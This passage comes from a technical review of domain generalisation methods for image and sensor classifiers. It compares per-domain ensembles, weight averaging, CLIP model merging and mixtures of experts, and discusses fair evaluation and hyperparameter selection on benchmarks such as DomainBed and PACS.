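Zhou and colleagues tested the parts of the method mostly in domain adaptation, with unlabelled images from the target domain available in training. On a reduced version of DomainNet, replacing the experts with a single classifier lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 60.1%, and making each expert match the training target separately lowered it to 60.2%. Both results favour a jointly trained ensemble, but they don't show how much of the gain would remain without data from the target domain. Using the true label instead of the expert's prediction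 as the training target lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

### Separate normalisation for each domain

An ensemble can share even more of its parameters. *Batch Normalization Embeddings for Deep Domain Generalization* (Segu, Tonioni and Tombari, 2020) uses one set of weights for all domains and keeps only the batch-normalisation statistics separate. Every normalisation layer stores the mean $\mu_d$ and variance $\sigma_d^2$ of its activations for each source $d$. Switching to another source's statistics gives a different submodel.

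The statistics also measure how much an image resembles each source. The method passes the image through the network once to compute the image's own means $\mu_x$ and standard deviations $\sigma_x$. Its distance from source $d$ is

$$\Delta_d(x)=\sum_{\text{layers}}\Big(\|\mu_x-\mu_d\|^2+\|\sigma_x-\sigma_d\|^2\Big).$$

The network then makes a prediction $f(x\mid d)$ with each source's statistics, and the method combines them with weights that are larger for closer sources:

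$$F(x)=\frac{\sum_d f(x\mid d)/\Delta_d(x)}{\sum_d 1/\Delta_d(x)}.$$

If the three distances are 1, 2 and 4, the weights are 57%, 29% and 14%. Adding 100 to each distance makes the weights nearly equal, at 34%, 33% and 33%. An image far from every source can therefore receive an almost even blend of the submodels, which is more cautious than the extreme weights that density ratios can produce.

On PACS with ResNet-18, the average accuracies were:

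| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled data, one set of statistics | 78.5% |
| Pooled data, statistics kept from pretraining | 79.6% |
| Separate statistics, distance weights only at test time | 78.6% |
| Separate statistics, distance weights in training too | 80.2% |
| The same, after a warm-up phase | 83.1% |
| Learned domain classifier instead of distances | 79.1% |
| The same, trained with domain labels | 74.9% |

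Separate statistics for each source added almost nothing on their own. As with DAEL, the submodels had to train as an ensemble. The improvement came from training the network with the same weighted combination it would use at test time, after a warm-up phase in which each source's statistics settled.

The last two rows show how learned weights can fail. Without domain labels, the domain classifier always chose the same source, so the network effectively used only one submodel. With labels, it identified the domain correctly 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the distances in the full method, but its final predictions were eight points less accurate. Recognising known domains better evidently did not help it weight the submodels for an unknown one. Segu and colleagues suggest that it overfitted the training data.

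The distance weights contain some information about which submodel is likely to be right. In a network trained without them, the submodel closest to each test image was right 72.2% of the time, the second closest 64.6% and the farthest 58.1%. But a weighted blend of all three did better than the closest alone, scoring 78.6% in the same kind of network. With AlexNet, pooled training scored 67.9%, equal weights 69.8% and distance weights 72.2%, so equal weights achieved nearly half of the distance weights' gain over pooled training.

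The changes on the two most variable styles of PACS show a pattern across the four methods:

| Method | Pooled average | Ensemble average | Change on cartoons | Change on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancini and colleagues | 67.1% | 70.3% | +3.7 | +6.0 |
| D'Innocente and Caputo | 79.6% | 80.7% | −3.5 | +8.6 |
| DAEL | 79.5% | 83.4% | −1.5 | +9.7 |
| Segu and colleagues | 78.5% | 83.1% | +5.9 | +8.8 |

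Each method gained most on sketches, the style that looks least like a blend of the other three. If the ensembles worked by finding the right blend of sources, sketches should have been among their hardest cases. Part of the gain may come from averaging itself, which weight averaging can provide without specialised submodels.

### Scarce data, rising cost and shared errors

Splitting the data by domain leaves less training data for each submodel. With sketches held out, PACS has 6,062 training images, but the submodel for photos is trained on only 1,670 of them. Zhou and colleagues found that individual submodels were weak and varied widely in accuracy before joint training, which they attribute to overfitting. Shared layers reduce this problem because they are trained on every source domain, but they also make the submodels more alike.

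The shortage is worse when there are many domains. iWildCam has about 630 photographs per camera on average, or three or four for each of its 182 species. A separate classifier for each camera would have almost no training examples of most species. An engineer could group similar cameras, but would have to decide which differences between them matter.

Storage and computing time depend on how much the submodels share. With separate networks, both grow in proportion to the number of domains. Mancini's design adds only a small classifier for each source. Segu's adds even fewer stored numbers, but it has to process every image $K+1$ times, once to measure the distances and once with each source's statistics. That is manageable for three styles, but hundreds of cameras would require a lot of computation.

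The weighting is least reliable on unfamiliar domains, where it matters most. A domain classifier has to attribute every image to the training sources, even an image unlike any of them, because its probabilities add up to one. Distances aren't always informative either. When Segu and colleagues held out sketches, their method could hardly distinguish paintings from photos, although it had trained on both. Paintings were on average almost as close to the photo statistics as to their own. Converted into weights, those average closeness values would give 39% to the submodel for paintings and 38% to the one for photos.

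No choice of weights can correct an error that all the submodels share. If every submodel gives "guitar" a higher probability than "dog" for a picture of a dog, so does every weighted average of them. Shared errors are likely when the submodels start from the same pretrained network, or when all the sources contain the same misleading cue. A blend can still be right when every submodel's first choice is wrong, if those choices differ. For a picture of a cat, if one submodel gives 50% to dog and 45% to cat, and another gives 50% to horse and 45% to cat, an equal blend chooses cat.

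## Does specialising by domain help, or only averaging?

The gain from a per-domain ensemble may come from each submodel's knowledge of its own domain, or from averaging itself, which cancels some of the models' partly random errors. If averaging explains the whole gain, an ensemble of models each trained on all the source domains should do just as well, and an engineer who can pool the data has no reason to split it by domain.

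Random errors are large on new domains. In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) tracked networks during training on TerraIncognita, the camera-trap dataset. Accuracy stayed steady on the source locations but swung widely from one checkpoint to the next on the held-out location.

### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

An output ensemble runs $M$ models on the same input and averages their predictions. Weight averaging instead averages the models' parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ and runs a single network:

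$$f_{\text{ens}}(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}f(x,\theta_m),\qquad f_{\text{avg}}(x)=f(x,\bar\theta),\qquad \bar\theta=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m.$$

The ensemble takes $M$ times as much computation at test time, and the averaged network takes no more than one model.

The two give nearly the same predictions if the models are close together. Write each model as $\theta_m=\bar\theta+\delta_m$ and expand its output around the average:

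$$\frac1M\sum_m f(\theta_m)\approx f(\bar\theta)+\nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot\frac1M\sum_m\delta_m+\frac{1}{2M}\sum_m\delta_m^\top\nabla^2 f(\bar\theta)\,\delta_m.$$

The deviations $\delta_m$ add up to zero, so the middle term vanishes and the remaining difference grows with the square of the distance from the average weights. For example, suppose a model has one weight $w$ and outputs $w^2$. Two models with weights 1.0 and 1.2 have an average output of 1.22, and a model with their average weight, 1.1, outputs 1.21. Two models with weights 0 and 2.2 have the same average weight, but their average output is 2.42. Arpit and colleagues measured the last term on images from unseen domains and found it mostly close to zero.

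Averaging the weights of two models can produce a useless model if the weights are far apart, even if the two models agree on every input. Consider a network that outputs $a_1\max(0,b_1x)+a_2\max(0,b_2x)$. With weights $(a_1,b_1,a_2,b_2)=(1,1,-1,-1)$, it outputs $x$. Swapping its two units gives $(-1,-1,1,1)$, which also outputs $x$. Averaging the two sets of weights gives all zeros, so the resulting network outputs 0 everywhere. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually avoid this problem, which is why nearly all the methods below start from a pretrained model.

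### What averaging pooled models gains

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages the weights that a single network passes through while training on the pooled sources. It uses the validation loss to choose which stretch of training to average, which requires three extra hyperparameters and frequent validation. Arpit and colleagues found that averaging the weights from every step, from near the start of training to the end, worked almost as well. They then combined the outputs of the averaged networks from several independent runs, which they call an ensemble of averages.

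Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, averaged weights across independent training runs rather than along a single run. Their method, DiWA, starts every run from the same pretrained network but varies the learning rate, image edits and other settings. It then averages the weights of either all the resulting models or a selection. The selection process considers models in order of validation accuracy and keeps each one that doesn't lower the averaged model's validation accuracy.

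Arpit and colleagues compared several of these methods on five datasets from DomainBed, the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released. Every model used the same backbone, a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet:

| Training on pooled sources | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.4% | 77.1% | 66.6% | 48.3% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
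| Output ensemble of ERM models | 87.6% | 78.5% | 70.8% | 49.2% | 47.7% | 66.8% |
| SWAD (2021) | 88.1% | 79.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| Moving average of one run (2021) | 87.5% | 78.2% | 70.6% | 50.3% | 46.0% | 66.5% |
| Ensemble of averages (2021) | 88.6% | 79.1% | 72.5% | 52.3% | 47.4% | 68.0% |

The SWAD scores come from the SWAD paper, and the other rows are new runs. Averaging weights along one training run added 2.5 points to ERM with almost no extra computation, and the ensemble of averages added 4.0. Arithmetic meta-learning gained 1.7 points over ERM on the same datasets and backbone. Ramé and colleagues report that in 2022 DiWA set new best results on all the real-world datasets in DomainBed.

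None of these models specialises in a domain, so averaging can produce gains of this size by itself. Much of the gain isn't specific to new domains. When Arpit and colleagues trained and tested on a mix of all the Office-Home styles, the moving average raised accuracy from 77.1% to 83.6%, a larger gain than on unseen styles. On PACS, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.8%.

Averaging also makes it easier to choose a checkpoint without target data. Within single runs on TerraIncognita, the rank correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.03 to 0.30 for ordinary checkpoints and 0.52 to 0.90 for averaged ones, depending on the hidden location. But across independent runs, source accuracy was still a poor predictor of which model would do best on the target, which is a reason to combine the runs instead of picking one.

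### The errors that averaging removes

Cha and colleagues attribute their gains to flatter minima, which weight averaging tends to find. Ramé and colleagues object that flatness on the source domains doesn't limit the error on a different distribution. They also point out that sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for flat regions directly, does worse than weight averaging on unseen domains. Combining the two methods helps on data from the source domains but not on unseen ones.

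Their own explanation splits the expected error into four parts. For squared error and $M$ models from the same random training procedure, the expected error of the averaged network on the target is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^T}\Big[\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The bias is the gap between the correct answer and the average prediction over all possible runs. The variance measures how widely the predictions of single runs scatter around that average, and the covariance measures how much two runs err in the same direction. The last part, locality, depends on how far the models' weights lie from their average.

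If the squared bias is 0.04, the variance 0.06 and the covariance 0.03, one model has an expected error of 0.10. Ignoring the locality term, averaging 20 models lowers this to $0.04+0.003+0.0285=0.0715$, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.07. If all the runs made identical predictions, the covariance would equal the variance and averaging would not reduce the error. DiWA uses independent runs to lower the covariance, but the runs must stay similar enough for their weights to average well.

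Ramé and colleagues connect these parts to the two kinds of shift that Ye and colleagues measured. A well-trained model learns the labelling rule of the source domains. If the target has a different rule for the same inputs, every run makes the same mistake, and averaging can't remove this bias. In Ramé and colleagues' experiments, weight averaging failed on Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses in the target domain.

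Variance rises as the target's inputs move away from the sources, because training constrains the predictions less there. This has been proved for very wide networks under simplifying assumptions. It could explain why the per-domain ensembles gained most on sketches, even if specialised knowledge played no role.

The formula doesn't cover per-domain submodels, because they come from different training data and so have different biases. This is where specialising could help. If $K$ submodels have biases $b_k$, variances $v_k$ and independent random errors, the expected squared error of their average prediction is

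$$\Big(\frac1K\sum_k b_k\Big)^2+\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k v_k.$$

If one submodel's answer is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, averaging them cancels the biases. Averaging models trained on pooled data can't do this, because they all share the same bias.

But splitting the data by domain increases each model's variance. If variance is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, each of $K$ specialists trained on equal shares of the data has $K$ times the variance of one pooled model. Averaging the specialists only brings the variance back to that of a single pooled model. To beat an average of pooled models, the specialists have to reduce bias by more than averaging the pooled models reduces variance.

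### Merging CLIP models from separate sources

In *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), Ding, Liang and colleagues argue that domains compete when one model trains on all of them. Late in ERM training on TerraIncognita, the loss on one location often rose as the loss on another fell.

Their method, HAM, fine-tunes a copy of CLIP's image encoder for each source domain and merges the copies into one network. Each copy also trains on images from other domains that it classifies more confidently than it classifies its own images on average. A penalty discourages weight changes that oppose the average change across the copies. HAM then takes a moving average of each copy's weights, discards the smallest changes and averages the rest.

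HAM scored 79.0% over the five DomainBed datasets, compared with 75.6% for ERM on pooled data. Specialising by domain may not explain the whole gap, because HAM also averages weights and this ERM doesn't. CLIPood is a closer rival. It fine-tunes a single CLIP model and uses the moving-average scheme that HAM adopted. Its five listed scores average 78.2%, although the paper gives the average as 78.6%.

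On two of the datasets, Ding and colleagues also tested HAM without the borrowed images:

| Training | TerraIncognita | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| One model, pooled data (ERM) | 59.7% | 83.2% |
| One model with a moving average (CLIPood) | 59.0% | 86.7% |
| One model per source, merged | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| The same, with images borrowed from other sources (HAM) | 61.4% | 87.3% |

Merging strictly separate specialists did worse than CLIPood on both datasets, and on TerraIncognita it scored almost five points lower than ERM. HAM scored highest only when its copies also trained on images from one another's domains, which made them less specialised but also gave each copy more training data.

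Ding and colleagues did not compare HAM with SWAD, the ensemble of averages or DiWA. With an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, HAM averaged 66.4% on the same five datasets as in Arpit's comparison, where a moving average of one pooled run scored 66.5%. The two teams tuned their models differently, so the 0.1-point gap is not meaningful. But HAM already includes a moving average, and its specialists added no visible gain over that.

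Chaves, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging*, study how to merge fine-tuned models without their training data. They found that CLIP models fine-tuned on different domains change their weights in more similar directions than models fine-tuned on different tasks. When they simply added up the changes from five of DomainNet's six domains, accuracy on the sixth averaged 5.4%, compared with 56.1% for CLIP without fine-tuning, probably because adding five similar changes moved the weights much too far.

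Their method, SCORE, treats the change in each layer as a matrix and finds its strongest directions by singular value decomposition. It builds a shared set of directions from all the models and rewrites each model's change in terms of them. It keeps the diagonal entries, which measure movement along a shared direction, and removes unusually large off-diagonal entries, which mix one direction with another. Then it adds up the results.

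Across eight datasets, including skin and retina images, the average accuracies with a small CLIP model were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 55.6% |
| Output ensemble of the specialists | 64.6% |
| Best earlier merging method | 65.0% |
| SCORE | 65.7% |

Chaves and colleagues did not include a model trained on pooled data, because their setting rules one out. Most of the gain over plain CLIP comes from datasets where CLIP does badly, such as camera-trap and skin images, and any fine-tuning for those tasks would probably help. Their results are useful when the data can't be pooled, but they don't show that separate training beats averaging pooled models.

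Because the target domain is unknown, both methods also weight every source equally, so the merged model can't give more weight to the domains that a new example most resembles.

### Experts shared by several domains

A mixture of experts can still process each input differently. It contains several small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that computes how much weight each expert gets for that input. Unlike the network of Mancini and colleagues, it doesn't have to assign one expert to each source domain.

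Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, use this design for features that are useful in only some domains. They prove that if a model must represent each class identically in every domain, adding domains can only reduce the label information it can keep. Their method, MESSI, therefore aligns features only between domains that use the same expert for the same class. It also trains the router to make confident choices and use all six experts, and penalises experts that produce similar features.

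The proof is an argument against forcing features to match across all domains. Pooled ERM doesn't force them to match, so the proof doesn't apply to averaging pooled models.

On four DomainBed datasets, MESSI averaged 66.2%, compared with 61.9% for ERM with the same backbone. Nguyen and colleagues ran further tests on PACS to find the source of the gain:

| Version | PACS accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM, no experts | 86.2% |
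| Experts without alignment | 89.1% |
| Experts, all domains aligned | 87.1% |
| Experts, randomly chosen alignment | 87.0% |
| Experts, alignment chosen by the router | 89.0% |
| The same, with confident and balanced routing (MESSI) | 90.9% |

Adding experts accounts for 2.9 points of the 4.7-point gain. Alignment chosen by the router did no harm, unlike the other kinds of alignment, but it helped only with the extra routing terms. The full version scored 1.8 points higher than plain experts, with a reported uncertainty of 0.7.

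The main comparisons for MESSI include other mixtures of experts, but no weight averaging or ensembles of models trained on pooled data. MESSI took about 12 times as long to train as ERM with a ResNet-50. In that time, an engineer could train about a dozen ResNet-50s with ERM and average them.

### Specialists that forget

Fine-tuning on narrow data can also damage what a pretrained model already does well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better*, took eight CLIP models, each fine-tuned for one task, such as recognising cars, textures, traffic signs or handwritten digits. They tested these on 13 other datasets, including flowers, pets and food, with three sizes of CLIP:

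| Model | Small | Large | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 61.5% | 66.4% | 67.8% |
| Fine-tuned models, average score | 49.7% | 64.3% | 65.6% |
| One model with averaged weights | 61.3% | 67.7% | 68.2% |

The fine-tuned models scored below the pretrained one at every size. Averaging their weights brought the score back to just below or slightly above the pretrained model's. An average of eight models keeps only an eighth of the changes unique to each one, so it stays fairly close to the pretrained network.

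These specialists differ by task as well as domain, and training a model to tell cars apart is unlikely to make it better at classifying flowers. A per-domain model fine-tuned on photographs of dogs and guitars at least learns the classes it will need to recognise in sketches. The result is therefore weak evidence against per-domain models, but it shows that averaging can help by undoing the effects of specialisation.

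### Changing only how the data are divided

A fair test would change only how the data is divided. An experimenter could train one model on each source domain, then shuffle the same images into groups of the same sizes and train one model on each group. Both sets of models would start from the same pretrained network, train for the same number of steps and use the same rule for combining them. Any difference in accuracy on the hidden domain would come from specialising. Training a third set of models on all the images, for the same number of steps, would show how much splitting the data reduces accuracy.

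Among recent work on merging, the experiments of Ding and colleagues come closest to testing whether specialising helps, but each strict specialist was trained on only one source's images, while the pooled model was trained on them all. The specialists' low score on TerraIncognita could therefore come from specialising or from having less data per model. Mancini and colleagues varied how far their classifiers specialised while keeping the data and backbone fixed. The average on PACS hardly changed, but the rule for weighting the classifiers changed as well.

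The answer may also differ between datasets, as it did when Shi and colleagues compared random groups with real domains for Fish.

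## Do the gains survive equal tuning and stronger pretraining?

Nearly every gain reported so far comes from a team testing its own method. The team has a reason to tune that method carefully, and it often takes the baseline's score from an older paper that used a smaller network or fewer tuning runs. Measuring how much of a gain comes from the method itself requires training all the methods with the same network, data and number of tuning runs, and choosing their settings without using the target domain.

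### Choosing settings without target data

Every method has a learning rate to tune. Mixup also has the parameter $\alpha$, which controls how evenly it blends examples, and MLDG has a step length and a weight for the meta-test loss. In ordinary supervised learning, an engineer tries several settings and keeps the one that scores best on a held-back part of the training data. This works because the held-back data resemble the test data, but in domain generalisation they may not. If one setting scores 95% on held-back source data and 60% on the target, and another scores 93% and 70%, the engineer will pick the first, which does worse on the target.

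Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat the choice of settings as part of the learning problem. It requires an assumption about how the target relates to the sources, just as training does, so they consider a method incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its hyperparameters. DomainBed, their test suite, implements three rules:

| Rule | How it picks a setting | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
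| Training-domain validation | Hold back 20% of each source domain, pool these examples and take the setting with the highest accuracy on them | The target resembles the pooled sources |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | For each setting, train one network without each source domain in turn, test it on that domain and average the scores; retrain the winner on all the sources | All domains, the target included, are draws from one distribution over domains |
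| Oracle selection | Take the setting with the highest accuracy on held-back target data | Target data are available, which domain generalisation forbids |

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation simulates domain shift much as MLDG does, by testing each network on a source domain left out of its training. It needs a separate network for each source domain at every hyperparameter setting, and each network trains on one domain fewer than the final model. On PACS, the settings for a model trained on three domains are therefore chosen by testing networks trained on two. For ERM, this method did no better than training-domain validation on any of DomainBed's datasets.

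Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report oracle results separately and limit them to 20 queries of the target data, one per hyperparameter setting, with no early stopping. Even with these limits, oracle selection raised ERM's average accuracy over seven datasets from 67.0% to 68.9%. Most of the increase came from Colored MNIST and from TerraIncognita, where accuracy rose from 47.2% to 52.7%. A team that tuned its method on target data and its baseline on source data could therefore report a gain of about two points even if the method had no effect.

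### Nine methods under the same conditions

The first DomainBed comparison covered seven datasets and nine algorithms. The algorithms were ERM, inter-domain mixup, MLDG, invariant risk minimisation, a method that gives more weight to domains with large errors, and four that match feature distributions across domains. For each algorithm and held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the entire study twice with new settings, initial weights and data splits, because a method can also score best through a lucky search. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

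With training-domain validation, the accuracies on the five datasets of natural images, and the average over all seven, were:

| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 67.0% |
| Inter-domain mixup | 77.7% | 84.3% | 69.0% | 48.9% | 39.6% | 67.1% |
| MLDG | 77.1% | 84.8% | 68.2% | 46.1% | 41.8% | 66.8% |

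No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. These figures come from the paper's first version, published in July 2020, and later papers quote slightly different ones. For example, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) lists 68.1% for mixup on Office-Home and 66.5% for ERM, which is about the same gap as in the first version.

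The comparison provides little evidence about augmentation because every method, including ERM, trained with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey on all the natural images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this augmentation helps explain why their ERM beat the best published averages, for instance by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They also credit a larger network and careful tuning, and point out that rival methods might improve with the same techniques. The result is evidence about mixup and MLDG, but not about targeted edits or per-domain ensembles, which they did not test.

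### What an average can hide

Mixup's average is almost identical to ERM's because its gains and losses cancel. It gained 1.5 points on Office-Home and lost 1.6 on DomainNet. Across all three selection rules, the gain ranges from 0.9 to 1.5 points and the loss from 1.3 to 1.6. The rules choose among many of the same networks, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but it makes luck in the selection a less likely explanation. Mixup's 1.7-point gain on TerraIncognita almost disappears under the other two rules.

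MLDG beat ERM on DomainNet under every model-selection rule, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. DomainNet has six domains, so MLDG can simulate domain shift with five source domains instead of the usual three. The result is consistent with the complaint that most benchmarks have too few source domains for meta-learning, though one dataset can't establish it.

The two digit datasets also narrow the gaps between the algorithms' averages, because they make up two sevenths of each average and the algorithms score almost the same on them. With training-domain validation, all nine algorithms scored between 97.9% and 98.1% on Rotated MNIST, and they were almost as close on Colored MNIST. An engineer who expects a particular kind of shift will learn more from the dataset that resembles it than from the average.

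The benchmark can mislead in another way if information about the target leaks into the model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for leaks through pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared fine-tuning, which changes the whole network, with linear probing, which trains only the last layer and leaves the pretrained features as they are. If probing does as well as fine-tuning, the features needed for the target were already there. On PACS they found:

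| Held-out style | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Distance from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 97.7% | 97.4% | 104 |
| Art painting | 71.8% | 86.1% | 128 |
| Cartoon | 53.8% | 80.4% | 149 |
| Sketch | 45.9% | 77.1% | 210 |

The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's features on two sets of images. The network gains more from learning on the sources when the style is farther from ImageNet. On Office-Home, probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%, a larger difference than any method achieved over ERM on that dataset in DomainBed. A method can therefore rank higher just by changing the pretrained weights less.

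Yu and colleagues recommend comparing methods on networks trained from scratch or pretrained without labels. With one network pretrained without labels, fine-tuning beat probing on Office-Home by 57.3% to 43.4%, which they interpret as a sign of less leakage. The evidence for less leakage is weaker, because another unlabelled pretraining method scored 7.5% with probing and 53.8% with fine-tuning. Probing may fail because a linear classifier can't use the features in their original form.

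They also recommend testing each trained model on several target domains. A team can follow DomainBed's rules and still leak information by using earlier target scores to narrow the settings it searches. Settings that suit one target by chance are less likely to suit three. On one group of targets in NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed in different surroundings, oracle selection added 1.26 points when each target had its own setting and 0.72 when all three had to share one. Across the four groups of targets they tried, sharing a setting reduced the gain from oracle selection by 35% to 79%.

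### A better-trained baseline

DomainBed tuned ERM's learning rate, batch size and a few other settings, but left much of the training procedure fixed. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, improved the rest of it and still used nothing but the ordinary loss on pooled data. Their procedure has these steps:

1. Start from a network with better pretrained weights.
2. Train the new final layer first, so that its random initial values don't disrupt the pretrained features.
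3. Train the whole network until accuracy on held-back source data stops improving, with two reductions in the learning rate along the way.
4. Train again for the same length of time on all the source data, including the part held back before.
5. Average the weights along the training run.

On the five natural-image datasets in DomainBed, with a ResNet-50, the averages were:

| Method | Average accuracy |
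|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2% |
| Inter-domain mixup | 63.4% |
| MLDG | 63.6% |
| SWAD | 66.9% |
| DiWA | 68.0% |
| ERM++ | 68.9% |
| DiWA added to ERM++ | 69.3% |

Mixup's average is below ERM's here only because of DomainNet, where mixup scored 39.2% and ERM 44.0%. Without that dataset, mixup would average 69.5% and ERM 69.2%.

When components of ERM++ were removed one at a time, the average fell by 3.0 points without weight averaging, 1.3 without the better initial weights and 1.2 without the held-back data. The other changes mattered less. With the older initial weights, ERM++ scored 67.6%, between SWAD and DiWA, so its lead over the best earlier methods depends partly on the better weights. DiWA adds 3.8 points to ERM but only 0.4 to ERM++, probably because ERM++ already averages weights.

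Better ordinary training clearly produced larger gains than mixup or MLDG had. But Teterwak and colleagues did not retrain either method with the new procedure, so we can't tell from the table whether either would add to those gains.

The choice of initial weights also affects results enough to distort comparisons between papers. Four versions of ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet gave averages between 62.3% and 68.4%. The version with the lowest average was more accurate on ImageNet than the version with the highest (80.4% against 79.0%), so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to choosing weights. The best weights were pretrained with AugMix, which blends differently edited versions of the same photograph and trains the network to give consistent predictions for them. Augmentation therefore contributed to ERM++ before any training on the source domains began.

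### Phone sensors, kitchens and motors

Two studies from 2026 repeat the comparison on data other than photographs. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran 410,400 experiments on recognising activities such as walking and sitting from three seconds of a phone's motion-sensor data. The target was either a new dataset, with different users and phones, or a new position on the body, such as the shin, with the same users and type of device. They combined 13 training objectives with five ways of initialising the network and four versions of its architecture, and chose settings using source data alone.

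When they changed only the training objective, no alternative significantly beat ERM on average across the four types of network. ERM++ came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points on new datasets. The share of runs that beat plain ERM, over all the settings tried, was:

| Method | New dataset | New position |
|---|---|---|
| ERM++ | 47.9% | 60.4% |
| SDMix, a form of mixup for sensor data | 42.2% | 54.0% |
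| MixStyle | 37.2% | 57.3% |
| Fish | 35.1% | 62.2% |
| DDG | 56.9% | 58.3% |

Fish had the highest share of any objective on new positions, with an average gain of 1.4 points, but lost 1.8 points on new datasets. This may be because meta-learning requires the shift to the target to resemble the shifts among the sources, which is more likely when only the position changes than when users, phones and recording methods change together.

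Dynamic domain generalisation (DDG) changes the architecture by building a layer's filters separately for each input from a blend of learned templates. It gained a significant 1.4 points on new datasets. It partly resembles a per-domain ensemble because the blend depends on the input, but no template belongs to a particular domain. Napoli and Borin tested neither per-domain ensembles nor MLDG.

Combinations of methods did better. ERM++ with DDG gained 2.9 points over plain ERM on new datasets, and the best combination gained 4.9 on new positions. These two ranked highest among 260 combinations by accuracy on the targets, which is a form of oracle selection, so the true gains are probably smaller. DDG's contribution looks more reliable, because it appears in all ten of the best combinations for new datasets and nine of the best ten for new positions.

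Napoli and Borin also measured how much accuracy is lost by using source data to decide when to stop training. Among the leading combinations that changed the objective, initialisation and architecture together, the gain over ERM on new positions was 2.0 points with source-based selection and 7.6 with the checkpoint that scored best on the target. On new datasets the gains were 2.3 and 4.3. They call this a major bottleneck. Some of the gap is luck, which no selection rule could recover. If 100 independent scores varied around the same average with a standard deviation of one point, the highest would on average be 2.5 points above it. Each of their runs had 100 checkpoints, although neighbouring checkpoints are not independent.

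Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, made a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods under equal tuning. None of the eight is mixup, MLDG or a per-domain ensemble, so the results concern only the wider question of whether specialised training beats ERM:

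| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal. That fits sentiment and perhaps the cartoon task, but the gains of 5.1 points on kitchen actions and 8.3 on motor faults are substantial. The best method for each task is hard to know in advance, however. MBCD scored highest on kitchen actions but got 69.1% on motor faults, slightly below ERM. An engineer would therefore match the column of best scores only by guessing the right method for every task.

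### Have large models already seen the target?

The doubt about image generators also applies to CLIP. If CLIP does well on sketches after fine-tuning on photos and paintings, it may have generalised, or it may have learned about sketches from the web images used in pretraining.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated the two explanations by controlling which styles the model saw. They started from 200 million images in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and labelled 19,000 of them by hand. The labels were "natural" for photographs, "rendition" for sketches, paintings and simplified graphics, and "ambiguous" for the rest. Classifiers trained with these labels then picked out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, with thresholds strict enough for 98% precision on validation data. The team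 removed images of the wrong style from the test sets in the same way, and trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Adding renditions more than doubled the accuracy on renditions, with almost no loss of accuracy on natural images. The mixed set also controls for the effect of the strict filtering. If the model trained on natural images had done badly only because the filter removed other useful images, the model trained on the mixed set should have done badly too, since the natural images in that set had passed the same filter.

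Adding more natural images did not close the gap. From 4 million to 57 million training images, models trained only on natural images stayed at about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on a random sample on most rendition tests. An earlier study had removed training images that closely resembled the test images and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that at least 11 million renditions remained in the training data after this removal.

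CLIP generalises across styles to some extent. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes, and models that had seen more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. The experiment covers only two broad styles and a small version of CLIP, but it is strong evidence that a web-trained model's high score on sketches does not demonstrate generalisation to an unseen style.

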